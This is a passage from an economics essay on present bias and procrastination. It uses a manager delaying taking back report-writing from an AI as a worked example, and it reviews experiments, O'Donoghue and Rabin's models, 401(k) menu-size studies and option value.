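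Cerrone et al. found much more self-knowledge. They recruited people online for three days of transcription work and made all payments on the third day; 115 people finished. Participants chose 4.17 more tasks, or 14 per cent more, for a later day than for the same day. They predicted a difference of 3.09, so they foresaw about three-quarters of the effect. The estimates of β for effort range from 0.70 to 0.79 and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88, which suggests that participants foresaw around 60 per cent of their bias.

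It isn't clear why the two results differ so much. Cerrone et al. criticise the earlier experiments for assuming that people are equally biased about effort and money. But imposing this assumption on their own data made participants look more sophisticated, so dropping it would not obviously bring the two results closer. People may find it easier to predict their mood over three days than over seven weeks.

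The disagreement matters little for option B if the manager can put it off from day to day, because she never does it with the figures from either experiment. Daily decisions also match these experiments better, since the experiments compare work today with work on another day. If she can decide only once a week, the level of β matters more. At Augenblick and Rabin's 0.83, she does B at once whatever she believes about herself, but with the middle of Cerrone et al.'s ranges, she still never does it.

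People sometimes choose to restrict their own future options, which suggests at least some self-knowledge. Laibson mentions a bank in the Philippines that offered customers a savings account with restricted withdrawals, which 28 per cent of them accepted. He also notes that very few firms sell products explicitly meant to help people bind themselves. He treats this as indirect evidence of naivety, since people who knew their own weaknesses would want such products. Neither observation gives a number for β̂. In their 2015 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that researchers are sometimes too quick to explain such commitments by sophistication. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be guarding against overeating, or may wrongly predict each time that she won't want more.

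### Money, effort and the size of present bias

The β of 0.7 used for the manager is lower than some of these estimates, but it isn't unusual. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) uses ⅔ in a model of employees who put off changing their savings rate, and cites an estimate of 0.70 from household finances, with a standard error of 0.11. The model assumes that employees are completely naive, partly because this makes procrastination stronger, so the model isn't further evidence that people are naive.

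Many older experiments measured present bias by offering a choice between, say, $10 today and $11 next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is the wrong test. A person who takes the later payment can spend her savings in the meantime, so unless she is short of cash, she should choose whichever payment makes her richer. Her choice then doesn't show when she would like to enjoy herself. They admit that many participants don't choose this way, and that nobody knows exactly what they are doing instead.

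Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, found present bias for effort but hardly any for money. Laibson gives their estimate of β for effort as 0.927, which is closer to no bias than the later estimates. Cerrone et al. cite a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer that found a similar difference across many studies. In Cerrone et al.'s own experiment, β for money was between 0.95 and 1.09, and the average participant showed no clear bias. But individuals varied a lot, and about as many favoured later payments as earlier ones.

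If the experiments measure effort correctly, the manager could therefore have a substantial bias about interviewing and briefing even if she handles the firm's money quite consistently. The experiments may even understate this bias. Reddinger (2025) asked people to divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks and found far more present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. Cerrone et al. carried out only one randomly chosen decision a day, so participants never knew whether a particular choice would count.

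Yet the experiment most like the manager's decision found little present bias. Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, asked people to complete a set of chores once during a four-day experiment. The number of chores depended on the day, and each day people could do them or wait, but they could not commit to a later date. Most preferred to get the chores over with. They did them immediately in 78 per cent of the choices between two dates, and in 52 per cent even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. To fit this behaviour, the β-δ formula needs a β above 1, the opposite of present bias. Of 82 participants, 50 were consistent in every test, so Freeman and Laughren could say little about whether people foresee their inconsistencies.

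Other experiments mostly ask how much work people want to do on each date. Freeman and Laughren study when a person will do a single task, the same decision that O'Donoghue and Rabin model, so their result is some evidence against that model. But their participants had a few short chores and would lose a payment if they missed the deadline, while the manager faces months of recruiting and no deadline. Freeman and Laughren suggest that people may have a bias towards starting tasks. If managers share it, they may be quicker to take up handback options that they can start and finish in an afternoon.

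## Does a partial or temporary handback help?

In the menu model, doing option A rules out option B for good, but few real decisions are so final. For example, a manager who means to hire two analysts could ask a colleague in finance to write the sales report until the analysts arrive. Someone with that much flexibility would surely do at least something.

O'Donoghue and Rabin partly accept this objection. At the end of *Choice and Procrastination* they discuss quick fixes, such as circulating a preliminary draft of a research paper or spending half an hour covering a leaking roof with a tarp. They expect quick fixes to make a person less likely to do nothing, but also less likely to do the full job. Once the tarp keeps the rain out, another week without a proper repair does little damage. They base this on what they call preliminary analysis and don't prove it.

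In the savings example, the quick fix works very well. If the saver leaves her $10,000 at 1 per cent for another year, she forgoes about $520 compared with the 6.2 per cent account. Once she has moved it to the 6 per cent account, a year's delay loses her only about $20, so she may never finish her search, but she already has nearly all of the gain. A temporary handback, by contrast, may bring a much smaller share of the benefit of a full one.

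### When a temporary handback gets something done

The next two examples use invented numbers to show how this could work for the manager, again with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98. She can do one thing a week. A temporary handback brings its benefit every week until a full handback replaces it.

Suppose first that the full handback is option B, which the naive manager puts off forever. B takes an effort of 40 and yields a benefit of 12 a week. Borrowing the colleague from finance takes an awkward conversation and an hour's briefing, an effort of 3, and yields 5 a week. She expects to do B next week, so she thinks she will need him for only one week. That week's benefit is worth 0.7 × 0.98 × 5 = 3.43 to her today, which is more than 3, so she borrows him.

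She then keeps him. With a person doing the sales report again, B would add only 7 a week for the same cost of 40, and she puts it off every week as before. Her long-run value is 242, much better than nothing but less than half of B's 548.

If the temporary handback costs 10 instead of 3, she doesn't take it, because 3.43 is less than 10. It then has the same cost (10) and benefit (5) as option A, which she carries out at once when it is her only option. So even if she is free to do A now and B later, she still does neither.

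A is harder to justify as a temporary step because the manager could avoid its cost altogether by waiting for B. When A was her only option, waiting a week only postponed the cost. A naive manager does a single task if its weekly benefit is at least 0.46 times its cost, but she takes a temporary step that she expects to replace in a week only if its weekly benefit is at least 1.46 times its cost.

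She would be more willing if she expected the step to last longer. Three weeks of A's benefits are worth 10.1 to her today, just enough to make A worthwhile. A manager who knows that recruiting takes months may accept a temporary handback that one who expects to hire quickly would think pointless.

Some temporary handbacks take effort every week. Suppose that approving the AI's drafts takes 3 units of effort each week and brings a benefit of 5 the week after. The manager approves this week's drafts because she expects to start B next week, and next week she does the same. After 14 weeks she has put in 42 units of effort, more than B would have taken, on an arrangement she meant to use once.

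### When it prevents the full handback

A temporary handback can also prevent a full one. Suppose the full handback still costs 40 but yields 20 a week. If it is the only option, the manager does it at once, because it is worth 646.0 to her this week and 644.8 if she waits until next week. But waiting loses her only 1.2, so a good enough temporary arrangement can make it worthwhile to wait.

Now suppose she can borrow the colleague at a cost of 2, for the same weekly benefit of 5. Borrowing him now and doing the full handback next week looks worth 646.3, slightly more than doing the full handback now, so she borrows him. Next week the full handback would add only 15 a week, which is 0.375 times its cost. That is too little to make her act, so she never does the full handback.

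| | Full handback yields 12 a week | Full handback yields 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Full handback now | 371.6 | 646.0 |
| Full handback next week | 375.9 | 644.8 |
| Temporary handback now, full handback next week | 376.4 | 646.3 |
| What she does without the temporary option | Nothing, ever | The full handback, at once |
| Long-run value of doing so | 0 | 940 |
| What she does with the temporary option | The temporary handback only | The temporary handback only |
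| Long-run value of doing so | 242 | 243 |

Almost the same small step gains her 242 in one case and loses her 697 in the other. Whether the step helps depends on what she would have done without it, and a director who offers it may not know that.

If the temporary step doesn't make the full handback any easier, a naive manager who takes that step first never goes on to the full handback. She takes the step only if delaying the full handback by a week looks worthwhile despite the effort the step requires. A week later, she has already made that effort and the benefit continues, so delaying another week looks even better.

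If the temporary step costs 2 and yields 5, the harm occurs only when the full handback's weekly benefit is between about 18.3 and 20.4. Below that range, she would have put off the full handback anyway. Above it, she does the full handback at once and ignores the temporary step. A sophisticated manager would finish the full handback by the second week, with or without the temporary option.

The temporary step can lead to the full one if it makes the full one easier. Suppose the manager has her own team write the sales report in the meantime, and a week of practice reduces the cost of the full handback from 40 to 32. The remaining benefit of 15 a week is then enough for her to complete the full handback the following week. This seems plausible for work that people relearn by doing it, but not if she borrows somebody from finance, because her team then gets no practice.

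She would also finish if the arrangement ended after a week and she couldn't renew it. Once the colleague had gone back to finance, she would face her original choice again and do the full handback at once. If she could borrow him again for another 2, she would do that every week instead of the full handback.

### Starting and not finishing

A full handback may take several steps and bring no benefit until the last one is done. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies a project with two stages. The first takes effort c and the second takes effort k, each in the period when the person does it. She receives a benefit v in every period after she completes the second stage, and nothing before then.

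She may put off the first stage forever, or complete it, intending to finish, and then put off the second forever. The second outcome is worse because she has wasted the effort of starting. When there is almost no ordinary discounting, a naive person completes a stage only if the effort it takes is below βv/(1 − β), where v is the weekly benefit. With β = 0.7 and v = 12, that limit is 28. Both stages must be below the limit, so for a given total effort she is most likely to finish if the two stages take equal effort.

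Suppose the manager's firm retrains two of its own staff to write the reports instead of hiring analysts. The total cost to her is 40 and the weekly benefit is 12, as for option B. She first has to organise a course and persuade two people to take it, then sit with them while they produce their first set of reports, checking every figure. The table shows what happens if she divides the cost in different ways, with δ at 0.98.

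| Cost of organising the course | Cost of supervising the first reports | Worth now, if she starts this week | Worth now, if she starts next week | What the naive manager does | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 369.6 | 368.1 | Starts and finishes | 537 |
| 10 | 30 | 372.8 | 368.3 | Starts but never finishes | −10 |
| 30 | 10 | 366.5 | 368.0 | Never starts | 0 |

If the work is split evenly, she completes a project that she would put off forever if she had to do it all in one week. If the first stage is easy, she organises the course and the two people attend it, but the AI goes on writing the reports. In any week she would rather supervise the first reports now (381.6) than never, but next week looks better (382.8).

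The manager would be less likely to finish if both stages brought a benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that moving part of a fixed total benefit to the end of the first stage has much the same effect as making the second stage more costly. In the even split, suppose the trained staff can spot some of the AI's mistakes as soon as they return from the course, which brings 4 of the weekly benefit of 12. Finishing then adds only 8 a week for a cost of 20, so the manager stops halfway, though she keeps the 4 a week.

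A person can waste any amount of effort on a project they never finish. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however costly the first stage is, there are projects on which a naive or partially naive person will complete that stage and never do the second. In one of their examples, a project takes 1,000 days at an effort of 8 and then one day at an effort of 16. A naive person might work the first 1,000 days and never do the final one.

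Partial self-knowledge can leave a person worse off than if she were either completely naive or completely sophisticated. It may lead her to start a project that a completely naive person would never begin, but not be enough to get her to finish it.

A person may also stop because she no longer thinks the project is worth finishing. In an example from *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, she counts future effort and rewards at half their value (β = ½) and must take two steps, requiring 1 and 4 units of effort, to earn a reward of 7. At the start, the steps seem to require 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 units and the reward seems worth 3.5, so she takes the first step. The second step then requires 4 units, but the reward still seems worth only 3.5, so she gives up. An observer who sees a half-finished retraining programme can't easily tell whether the manager has given up or still means to finish next week.

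### Who decides the schedule?

People often have some choice in how much of a job to do first. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a 12-hour project on which a person can work at most 8 hours a day. A naive person plans to do 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow, because present bias makes her leave as much as possible for later.

If the manager could divide the retraining as she liked, with at most 30 in any week, she would choose 10 now and 30 next week. Of the three divisions in the table, this one looks best to her today, but it is the only one in which she wastes effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, when ordinary discounting is negligible, letting a naive person set her own schedule makes her more likely to start a project and less likely to finish it. The effect on finishing can reverse if long days are inefficient, because she then has a reason to spread the work more evenly.

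*Time-Inconsistent Planning* describes a student who must complete two small projects in a three-week course. Doing one project in a week takes an effort of 4, doing both takes 9, and a week without projects takes 1. Finishing the course is worth 16 to her, but her β is ½, so she gives future efforts and rewards half their weight. By the second week she has done neither project and decides to do both in the third. In the third week, the effort of 9 outweighs the reward, which she values at 8, and she drops the course. She would have finished if the instructor had required the first project by the end of the second week.

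Firms may also run trials before they commit, and trials offer another way to keep starting without finishing. O'Donoghue and Rabin analyse a graduate student who explores possible dissertation topics. Exploring a topic reveals how good it is, and she can then develop it or try another. In their example, exploring a topic takes 20 units of effort, developing it takes 95, and the student's present bias is very slight (β = 0.99). She explores between 15 and 16 topics on average. Even after finding one good enough to develop, she has only a 48 per cent chance of ever developing it.

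A firm that keeps testing ways of giving reports back to its staff could be in the same position, though this is an inference. It could also have good reasons to keep testing. In this example, the student without present bias explores almost as many topics, but then develops the one she chooses.

### If the first stage wears off

People who take a course and then don't use what they learned gradually forget it. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider an extreme version, in which a person who doesn't finish immediately after starting has to repeat the whole first stage.

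The prospect of having to start again can make the manager finish. In the retraining example with costs of 10 and 30, she stops after the course if her staff remember everything. If they would forget it all within a week, she would have to organise another course before supervising them later. Waiting is then worth 368.3 to her and finishing now is worth 381.6, so she finishes.

But if the second stage is costly enough, she will still put it off. Suppose supervising the first reports costs 90 instead of 30. She organises the course, puts off the supervision until the training has worn off, and organises the course again. Because she is naive, each time she expects to finish. A firm in this position would keep paying for training and never give its staff the work.

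Real skills fade more slowly than this, so the threat is weaker and effort is wasted less often. Still, the example gives one reason why training that wears off may lead to a full handback when a comfortable temporary arrangement does not. The manager loses something if she leaves the training unused, whereas the colleague from finance keeps writing the sales report however long the manager waits.

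These results follow from the assumptions of the model, and O'Donoghue and Rabin don't test them on data. The closest they come is a suspicion, based on conversations with colleagues, that some new assistant professors do little research because they keep choosing the easier work of teaching.

### Do busy people procrastinate less?

*Choice and Procrastination* only conjectures that people with several projects procrastinate less. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a version of this in their paper on long-term projects, for a naive person who has identical two-stage projects and can do one stage of one project in each period. The more projects she has waiting, the more she loses by doing nothing today.

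Suppose the manager wants to take back several reports. Each costs 20 to start and 20 to finish and yields 4 a week, and ordinary discounting is negligible. If there are only one or two reports, she never starts. If there are five, she takes back three, one after another, and then stops, because with two left she loses too little by waiting. The last two stay with the AI however many reports she begins with.

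Having more projects helps less if they are easy to start and hard to finish. A manager may then start several before finishing any, and could even start them all and finish none. If she half-retrained five teams, for example, she would look busy while the AI still wrote every report.

There is some evidence that busy people finish overdue tasks sooner. Wilcox, Laran and colleagues (2016), in *How Being Busy Can Increase Motivation and Reduce Task Completion Time*, analysed 586,808 tasks that 28,806 people had entered in a task-management app. After missing a deadline, busy people took less time to complete the task than people who were not busy. In one of their experiments, with 201 participants, the researchers made some people feel busier by changing the labels on a rating scale. Those people were more motivated than the others to complete a task if they had missed its deadline, but not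 significantly more motivated to complete other tasks.

Wilcox and colleagues' explanation is that busy people believe they are using their time well, so a missed deadline feels less like a failure and discourages them less. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's explanation, by contrast, the person has more to lose by waiting. Wilcox and colleagues also cite earlier research in which busy people often took longer over their tasks. The manager has no deadline to miss, so these findings give little reason to think that a fuller diary would get her to start interviewing.

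## Do larger retirement-plan menus show procrastination?

In the menu model, adding a good option can stop a naive person from doing anything. Something similar seems to happen in American retirement plans, where employees are less likely to join if the plan offers more investment funds. A 401(k) plan lets employees put part of their pay into these funds before tax, and the employer often contributes too. In the first plans researchers studied, employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan, much as the manager's reports stay with the AI until she acts.

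### The 401(k) menu study

Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003), in *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, used 2001 records from plans run by Vanguard, an investment company. They began with almost 900,000 employees in 647 plans across 69 industries, then excluded anyone who was hired during 2001, was under 18, or earned less than $10,000 or more than $1 million. Of the remaining 793,794 employees, about 71 per cent contributed to their plan that year. The menus appeared to range from 2 to 59 funds.

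The researchers estimated how an employee's chance of contributing varied with the number of funds. They controlled for her pay, sex, age, length of service and neighbourhood wealth, and for plan-wide averages of most of these. They also controlled for the number of employees, the employer's matching rate, how many participants used the plan's website, and whether the plan offered loans or the company's own shares.

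Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds a plan offered. If the relationship is causal, an employer that raised its match from 50 to 61 cents per dollar could expect participation to rise by about 2 points, by the same estimates.

The researchers also plotted predicted participation, which falls from 75 per cent with two funds to about 60 per cent with 59. Both ends of this curve are unreliable. In *Choice Proliferation, Simplicity Seeking, and Asset Allocation* (2010), Iyengar and Kamenica re-examined the Vanguard records and concluded that the only entry with two funds was apparently a coding error. Only 18 plans offered 30 or more funds. Nine in ten offered between 6 and 20, and across that range the estimates imply a difference in participation of only 2 to 3 percentage points.

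### Did the longer menus cause the difference?

The study compares different firms in a single year, and employers helped choose their own menus. Low participation might therefore have led to longer menus, if firms whose staff were slow to join added funds to attract them. The controls make some such explanations less likely, but they can't rule out differences between firms that the records don't cover.

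Another problem is that the Vanguard data don't show how menus changed over time, as Huberman and Jiang (2006) point out in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*. The participants they studied had been with their employers for 11 years on average, so many must have joined when the menu was different. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues mention that the number of options in the average 401(k) plan rose by 21 per cent between 1998 and 2001. If someone joined in 1992, when her plan had six funds, and the plan had 15 by 2001, the study counts her as having joined despite having 15 to choose from.

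The researchers didn't have the menus either. They counted a fund only if at least one participant used it, so they may have missed some funds in plans with few participants. They argue that this works against their result, because it would make menus look shorter than they were in plans with low participation. They also think the error is small because the average plan had 1,486 employees. But Huberman and Jiang report that the median plan had only 282, so in many plans the error may be larger than the researchers thought. If they are right about its direction, correcting it would strengthen their result.

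It is still odd that a long menu would put anyone off. Huberman and Jiang found that participants typically used three or four funds, however many the plan offered. Of the roughly 640 plans, 596 offered a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most employees with 20 funds to choose from could have picked that one and ignored the rest.

### Two explanations

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues attribute their result to choice overload. They suggest that employees worry about choosing the wrong fund and would need a lot of time to compare the funds, so some give up on choosing. They don't cite O'Donoghue and Rabin, who had used retirement saving to illustrate their model of procrastination but had not tested the model on it.

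Procrastination could produce the same pattern if a longer menu makes people more ambitious. Suppose a naive employee, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98 a week as before, can join her plan by choosing the index fund, which takes an effort of 2 and brings a benefit of 1 a week. She could instead compare all the funds first and join with a better mix. The table uses invented numbers for the two ways of joining.

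| | Effort | Weekly benefit | Long-run value | Worth now, if she joins this week | Worth now, if she joins next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join with the index fund | 2 | 1 | 47 | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| Compare 5 funds, then join | 3 | 1.01 | 46.5 | 31.6 | 31.9 |
| Compare 30 varied funds, then join | 8 | 1.2 | 50.8 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| Compare 30 similar funds, then join | 8 | 1.01 | 41.5 | 26.6 | 28.5 |

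If the menu has five funds, an employee gains too little from comparing them, so she joins the retirement plan at once and picks the index fund. If it has 30 varied funds, comparing them is the better option, but she puts it off every week. She never joins, although the index fund is still available and takes no more effort to choose than it did on the smaller menu.

In this example the employee has no trouble choosing, unlike someone with choice overload. But overload can also lead to procrastination, as it did when the manager had ten similar ways to carry out option A. If the long list raised the effort of picking even the index fund from 2 to 2.5, she would put that off too.

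We need to find out whether the employees who didn't join were putting it off or had given up, and whether the extra funds deterred them by offering something better or by being hard to compare.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could ask employees who haven't joined their retirement plan whether they mean to, and by when, and then check what they do. If long menus cause procrastination, plans with more funds should have more people who say they will join soon and then don't, whereas if long menus make people give up, those plans should have more people who don't intend to join. Someone who has given up may still say that she intends to join, so the answers would need to be interpreted carefully. Most would-be savers in the survey by Choi and colleagues failed to follow through, but the survey covered a single company, so it can't show whether menu length made any difference.

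A required decision date would be a stronger test. Suppose some employees had to decide by the end of the month whether to join, while others could decide whenever they liked. The procrastinator in the example would join by the deadline, because either way of joining is worth far more to her than staying out. If the deadline closed the enrollment gap between long and short menus, this would suggest people with long menus had been delaying. It wouldn't show why, since a deadline would also work on someone who delays because the list is tiring. If the gap remained, at least some people were probably giving up.

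Adding near-duplicates of existing funds would help answer the second question. In the last row of the table, the 30 funds are so alike that comparing them has almost no benefit, and a naive employee who knows this immediately joins the plan with the index fund. Under choice overload, near-duplicates should also deter people, perhaps more than varied funds do, because it is harder to find a reason to prefer one.

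The Vanguard study counts funds but doesn't measure how similar they are. Some of the extra funds probably overlapped, since larger menus were more heavily weighted towards shares. Huberman and Jiang report that equity funds, which invest in shares, made up 53 per cent of the options in plans with ten or fewer, but 70 per cent in plans with more than 30. A typical recent menu has close to 12 equity funds but only about 4.5 fixed-income funds, which are mainly cash and bonds (CFA Institute, 2026). But those equity funds may still differ in ways that matter to an investor.

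If long menus only delay people who eventually join, the gap in participation between long-menu and short-menu plans should be widest among recent recruits and narrower among long-serving employees. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues could have checked this because they knew each employee's length of service, but they used it only as a control. A narrowing gap would not have been conclusive, since long-serving employees often faced shorter menus when they were hired.

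These differences would matter to the manager's director. If the manager is tired of comparing ten similar ways to return the sales report to the team, the director could cross out nine of them. That wouldn't help if the manager is putting off option B because it is the best one.

### What people choose from long menus

Iyengar and Kamenica studied how the size of a menu affects which option people choose. They let passers-by near Columbia University choose a gamble as payment for filling in a questionnaire. Some chose from three options and others from eleven, and both menus included a guaranteed $5. Sixteen per cent took the $5 from the short menu, but 63 per cent took it from the long one.

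The certain $5 was the simplest option and also the safest. In a second experiment, the simplest gamble was the riskiest, paying either $10 or nothing on the roll of a die. The other gambles paid a different amount for almost every number. Again 16 per cent chose the simple gamble from the short menu, compared with 57 per cent from the long one. Each group had only about 60 to 70 people, but the differences are very large.

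Everybody had to choose on the spot, so procrastination can't explain these results. The results suggest that long menus make people look for something easy to understand. Iyengar and Kamenica don't conclude that this is a mistake. If a short menu includes only the better options, people have more reason to trust a complicated option they don't understand when it appears there than when it appears on a long menu.

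The Vanguard records fit this explanation, though less clearly. For every ten extra funds in a plan, employees who had joined put 3.3 percentage points less of their contributions into equity funds, and the share with no equity funds at all was 2.9 points higher. None of the plans had a default investment, so these employees all had to choose their own funds. Cash and bond funds may have seemed simpler to them, but Iyengar and Kamenica say they have less evidence of what counts as simple in a retirement plan than in a set of gambles.

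If managers behave the same way, they may still act when given a long list of options for taking work back, but choose whichever is easiest to understand, such as approving each draft, even if another would do more good. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments was choosing how to take work back.

### How common is choice overload?

The idea of choice overload became well known through a jam experiment that Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, and which Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues describe in their 401(k) paper. The researchers set up a tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop and displayed either 6 or 24 jams. The large display attracted 60 per cent of passers-by, and the small one 40 per cent. But 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the large one. So about 12 per cent of all passers-by bought jam when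 there were 6 kinds, and about 2 per cent when there were 24.

In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but were later less satisfied with their chocolate and less likely to buy the brand again.

Neither experiment looks much like procrastination in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. Jam takes little effort to buy, and a shopper can eat it that evening, so present bias should encourage her to buy it now. She may have left the booth meaning to come back for a jar, but under their model she had little reason to wait.

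Other research connects large menus with delay more directly. Iyengar and Kamenica cite Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 work on deferred choice as evidence that people can become less willing to buy when they have more options. A buyer may put off the decision because she has two good options and can't find a reason to prefer either. She differs from O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinator, who has already decided which option she prefers.

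Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. The psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne tried to replicate the experiments with jam and chocolate and found no sign that larger selections deterred people. In 2010, he and his colleagues published a meta-analysis of 50 studies, which found an average effect of essentially zero, according to a summary on the blog Loku.

Overload could still happen in some situations despite an average effect of zero, because large menus could attract people in others. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev and co-authors concluded that overload is more likely when, for instance, the options are complex or people are unsure what they want. Both conditions seem to apply to many employees choosing investment funds, so the 401(k) result may be real even if the jam result is not typical.

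More options can also help. In a preregistered online experiment, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave more than 2,000 people £2.50 that they could donate to British charities. When offered more charities, people gave more and were happier with the experience. Yeganloo and colleagues call this evidence of "choice deprivation", the opposite of overload. But the result may not apply to retirement plans, because many people already know which causes they care about and few have a preferred bond fund. Participants also couldn't postpone the donation, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger menu leads to procrastination.

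### Do people who delay one decision also delay saving?

Even without evidence about menus, researchers can check whether employees who put off other things are also slow to join a retirement plan. Brown and Previtero (2014) did this in *Procrastination, Present-Biased Preferences, and Financial Behaviors*, using the timing of employees' health insurance choices. American employers often give staff a few weeks to choose a health plan, and Brown and Previtero classified anyone who waited until the last day as a procrastinator.

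Their first data set covers 2,674 people who started work at the University of Illinois in 2010. New employees had 30 days to choose a health plan, and 28 per cent waited until the last day. Only 7.5 per cent of the new employees had joined one of the university's optional savings plans by the end of the year. Those who had waited until the last day to choose a health plan were 2.4 percentage points less likely to have joined, which is about a third of the average rate.

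The second data set covers about 155,000 people in 27 retirement plans at 23 firms. Among those who joined within five years, procrastinators took 44 to 85 days longer to join, depending on how Brown and Previtero defined procrastination and which controls they used. They also contributed slightly less. In a third data set, on retirees from traditional pension schemes, procrastinators were about 5 percentage points less likely to take their pension as a regular income for life instead of a lump sum.

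Brown and Previtero argue that only present bias can explain all of these differences. Busy or disorganised people might miss a deadline or forget to join a plan, but they would have no obvious reason to contribute less once they had joined, or to prefer a lump sum. This part of the argument is fairly weak, because the procrastinators' contributions were lower by only about 0.1 per cent of pay, against an average of 7.2 per cent, and some of the estimates were not statistically significant. Plain impatience could also explain both the lower contributions and the preference for a lump sum, though impatient people would have little reason to leave a form until the last day.

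Some people may have waited until the last day because they were thinking carefully. Brown and Previtero tried to identify them by checking who had already submitted a choice and then changed it. These people contributed more than the other last-day choosers, which suggests that the two groups differ. But they didn't join their retirement plan any sooner, so the time people took to join, which is the outcome closest to the manager's delay, doesn't distinguish procrastination from careful thought.

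The measure also can't show whether people are naive. A sophisticated person might also leave a health-plan form to the last day, since she would lose little by waiting. And the records contain few personal details, so some other trait may make people late with both decisions. In the abstract of a later talk, CEPAR's *Procrastination, Retirement Savings, and Annuities*, Brown calls the tendency to procrastinate a personality trait.

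Brown and Previtero's measure could help explain the Vanguard result, although they did not study the number of funds. If long menus reduce participation by causing procrastination, they should reduce it more among people who leave their health-plan forms to the last day. Brown and Previtero's data cover only 27 plans, which may have too few different menus to test this, but a company with records from hundreds of plans could try.

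### Plans that enrol people automatically

All of the Vanguard plans in the 2001 data required employees to sign up. Many firms have since adopted automatic enrolment, which puts new employees into the plan unless they opt out. Blanchett and Finke (2020) report in *Bigger Is Better* that the share of Vanguard plans with this feature rose from 4 per cent in 2004 to 48 per cent in 2018. An employee who does nothing now starts saving in these plans, usually in a default fund with a ready-made mixture of investments.

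Blanchett and Finke examined whether the older research on menus still applied. They published their results in a 2019 white paper for Morningstar, an investment research company, and later in its magazine. They started with nearly 645,000 accounts in 545 plans at the end of 2018 (Morningstar, 2020). To study who accepts the default, they narrowed these to 73,537 people who had joined within the previous three years.

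Morningstar reports that 73.6 per cent of these people accepted the default in plans with about 10 funds, compared with 87.1 per cent in plans with about 30. That is an increase of about 0.7 percentage points for each extra fund. Blanchett and Finke conclude that larger menus are better, because the default is a better investment than most people would put together themselves. People who chose their own funds held more of them when the menu was larger, averaging 4.4 funds from a menu of 10 and 8.6 from a menu of 30, according to the pension trade body ASPPA. This conflicts with Huberman and Jiang's finding that people use three or four funds however many the plan offers.

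These results don't show whether a longer menu still discourages people from joining, because everyone in the data had already joined. The trade publication BenefitsPRO reported that larger menus were better for participation rates, but Blanchett and Finke did not measure participation. In a plan with automatic enrolment, a long menu could hardly keep people out by making them procrastinate, because people who do nothing stay enrolled.

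Even the effect on default acceptance is uncertain. The comparison of 73.6 with 87.1 per cent does not adjust for other differences between the plans. Blanchett and Finke also excluded plans in which fewer than half the participants used the default. They counted anyone with nearly all their money in a ready-made mix of investments as accepting the default, including people who may have chosen that mix deliberately.

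Comparing one plan before and after a change avoids the problem of comparing different employers. Blanchett and Finke cite Morrin and colleagues' study of the Oregon University System, which expanded its menu from 10 options to 19 in 2007. The share of participants who chose the default rose from 21.2 to 33.5 per cent. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the rise makes it more plausible that longer menus lead people to leave their investments to the default.

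Blanchett and Finke attribute their result to choice overload, since people with a long list may feel unable to choose. But some people who accept the default may be procrastinating, intending to pick their own funds next month. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* lists other reasons why defaults affect people so strongly, including the effort of opting out, inattention and a tendency to treat the default as a reference point. We can't tell these explanations apart just from whether people accept the default.

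Employers sometimes shorten their menus too. *Simplifying Choices in Defined Contribution Retirement Plan Design* examines how people already in a large firm's plan moved their money when the firm removed nearly half of its funds. To test either explanation of the 2001 result, researchers would need to study a plan that requires employees to sign up, and see whether more of those who hadn't joined did so after the menu was shortened.

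## How can procrastination be told from sensible waiting?

So far the manager has known exactly what each handback option would bring her, but a real manager would be less sure. She may suspect that the AI's reports contain expensive mistakes without knowing how many, or wonder whether the next version of the system will fix them. If she'll soon know more, she may be right to leave the work with the AI for now, although to her director this looks just like procrastination.

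### Waiting for news

Suppose option B still costs 40 but is equally likely to yield 12 a week or nothing, and an audit next week will show which. Twelve a week forever is worth 588 when δ = 0.98, so for a manager with no present bias, doing B now is worth ½ × 588 − 40 = 254. If she waits, she does B only if the audit shows that it yields 12 a week, in which case it is worth 588 − 40 = 548. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × ½ × 548 ≈ 268.5, so she waits because this is more than 254.

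The audit has a 50% chance of saving her a wasted effort of 40, and that chance is worth 19.6 to her today. The week's delay loses her 5.1, so she comes out 14.5 ahead. This gain is an example of option value, the benefit of waiting for information before taking a step that is hard to reverse.

In two economic models, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act afterwards. The first, from Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concerns whether to develop wild land when the development can't be undone and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for firms, which they introduce briefly in *The New Option View of Investment* (1995). For example, a firm might delay building a factory until it knows whether the price of its product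 will rise or fall. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two models are formally equivalent.

This limits how long the manager can sensibly wait. With the figures above, she should wait up to three weeks for the audit, but not four. If she is waiting for a new version of the AI that is due in two months, waiting is worth only about 233, so she should do B now.

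She also has to be able to learn without acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume the information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. An audit fits this assumption. But the manager may not find out whether her team can still write a good report until they try. In that case she learns nothing by waiting a week, and waiting is worth 248.9, less than the 254 from acting now.

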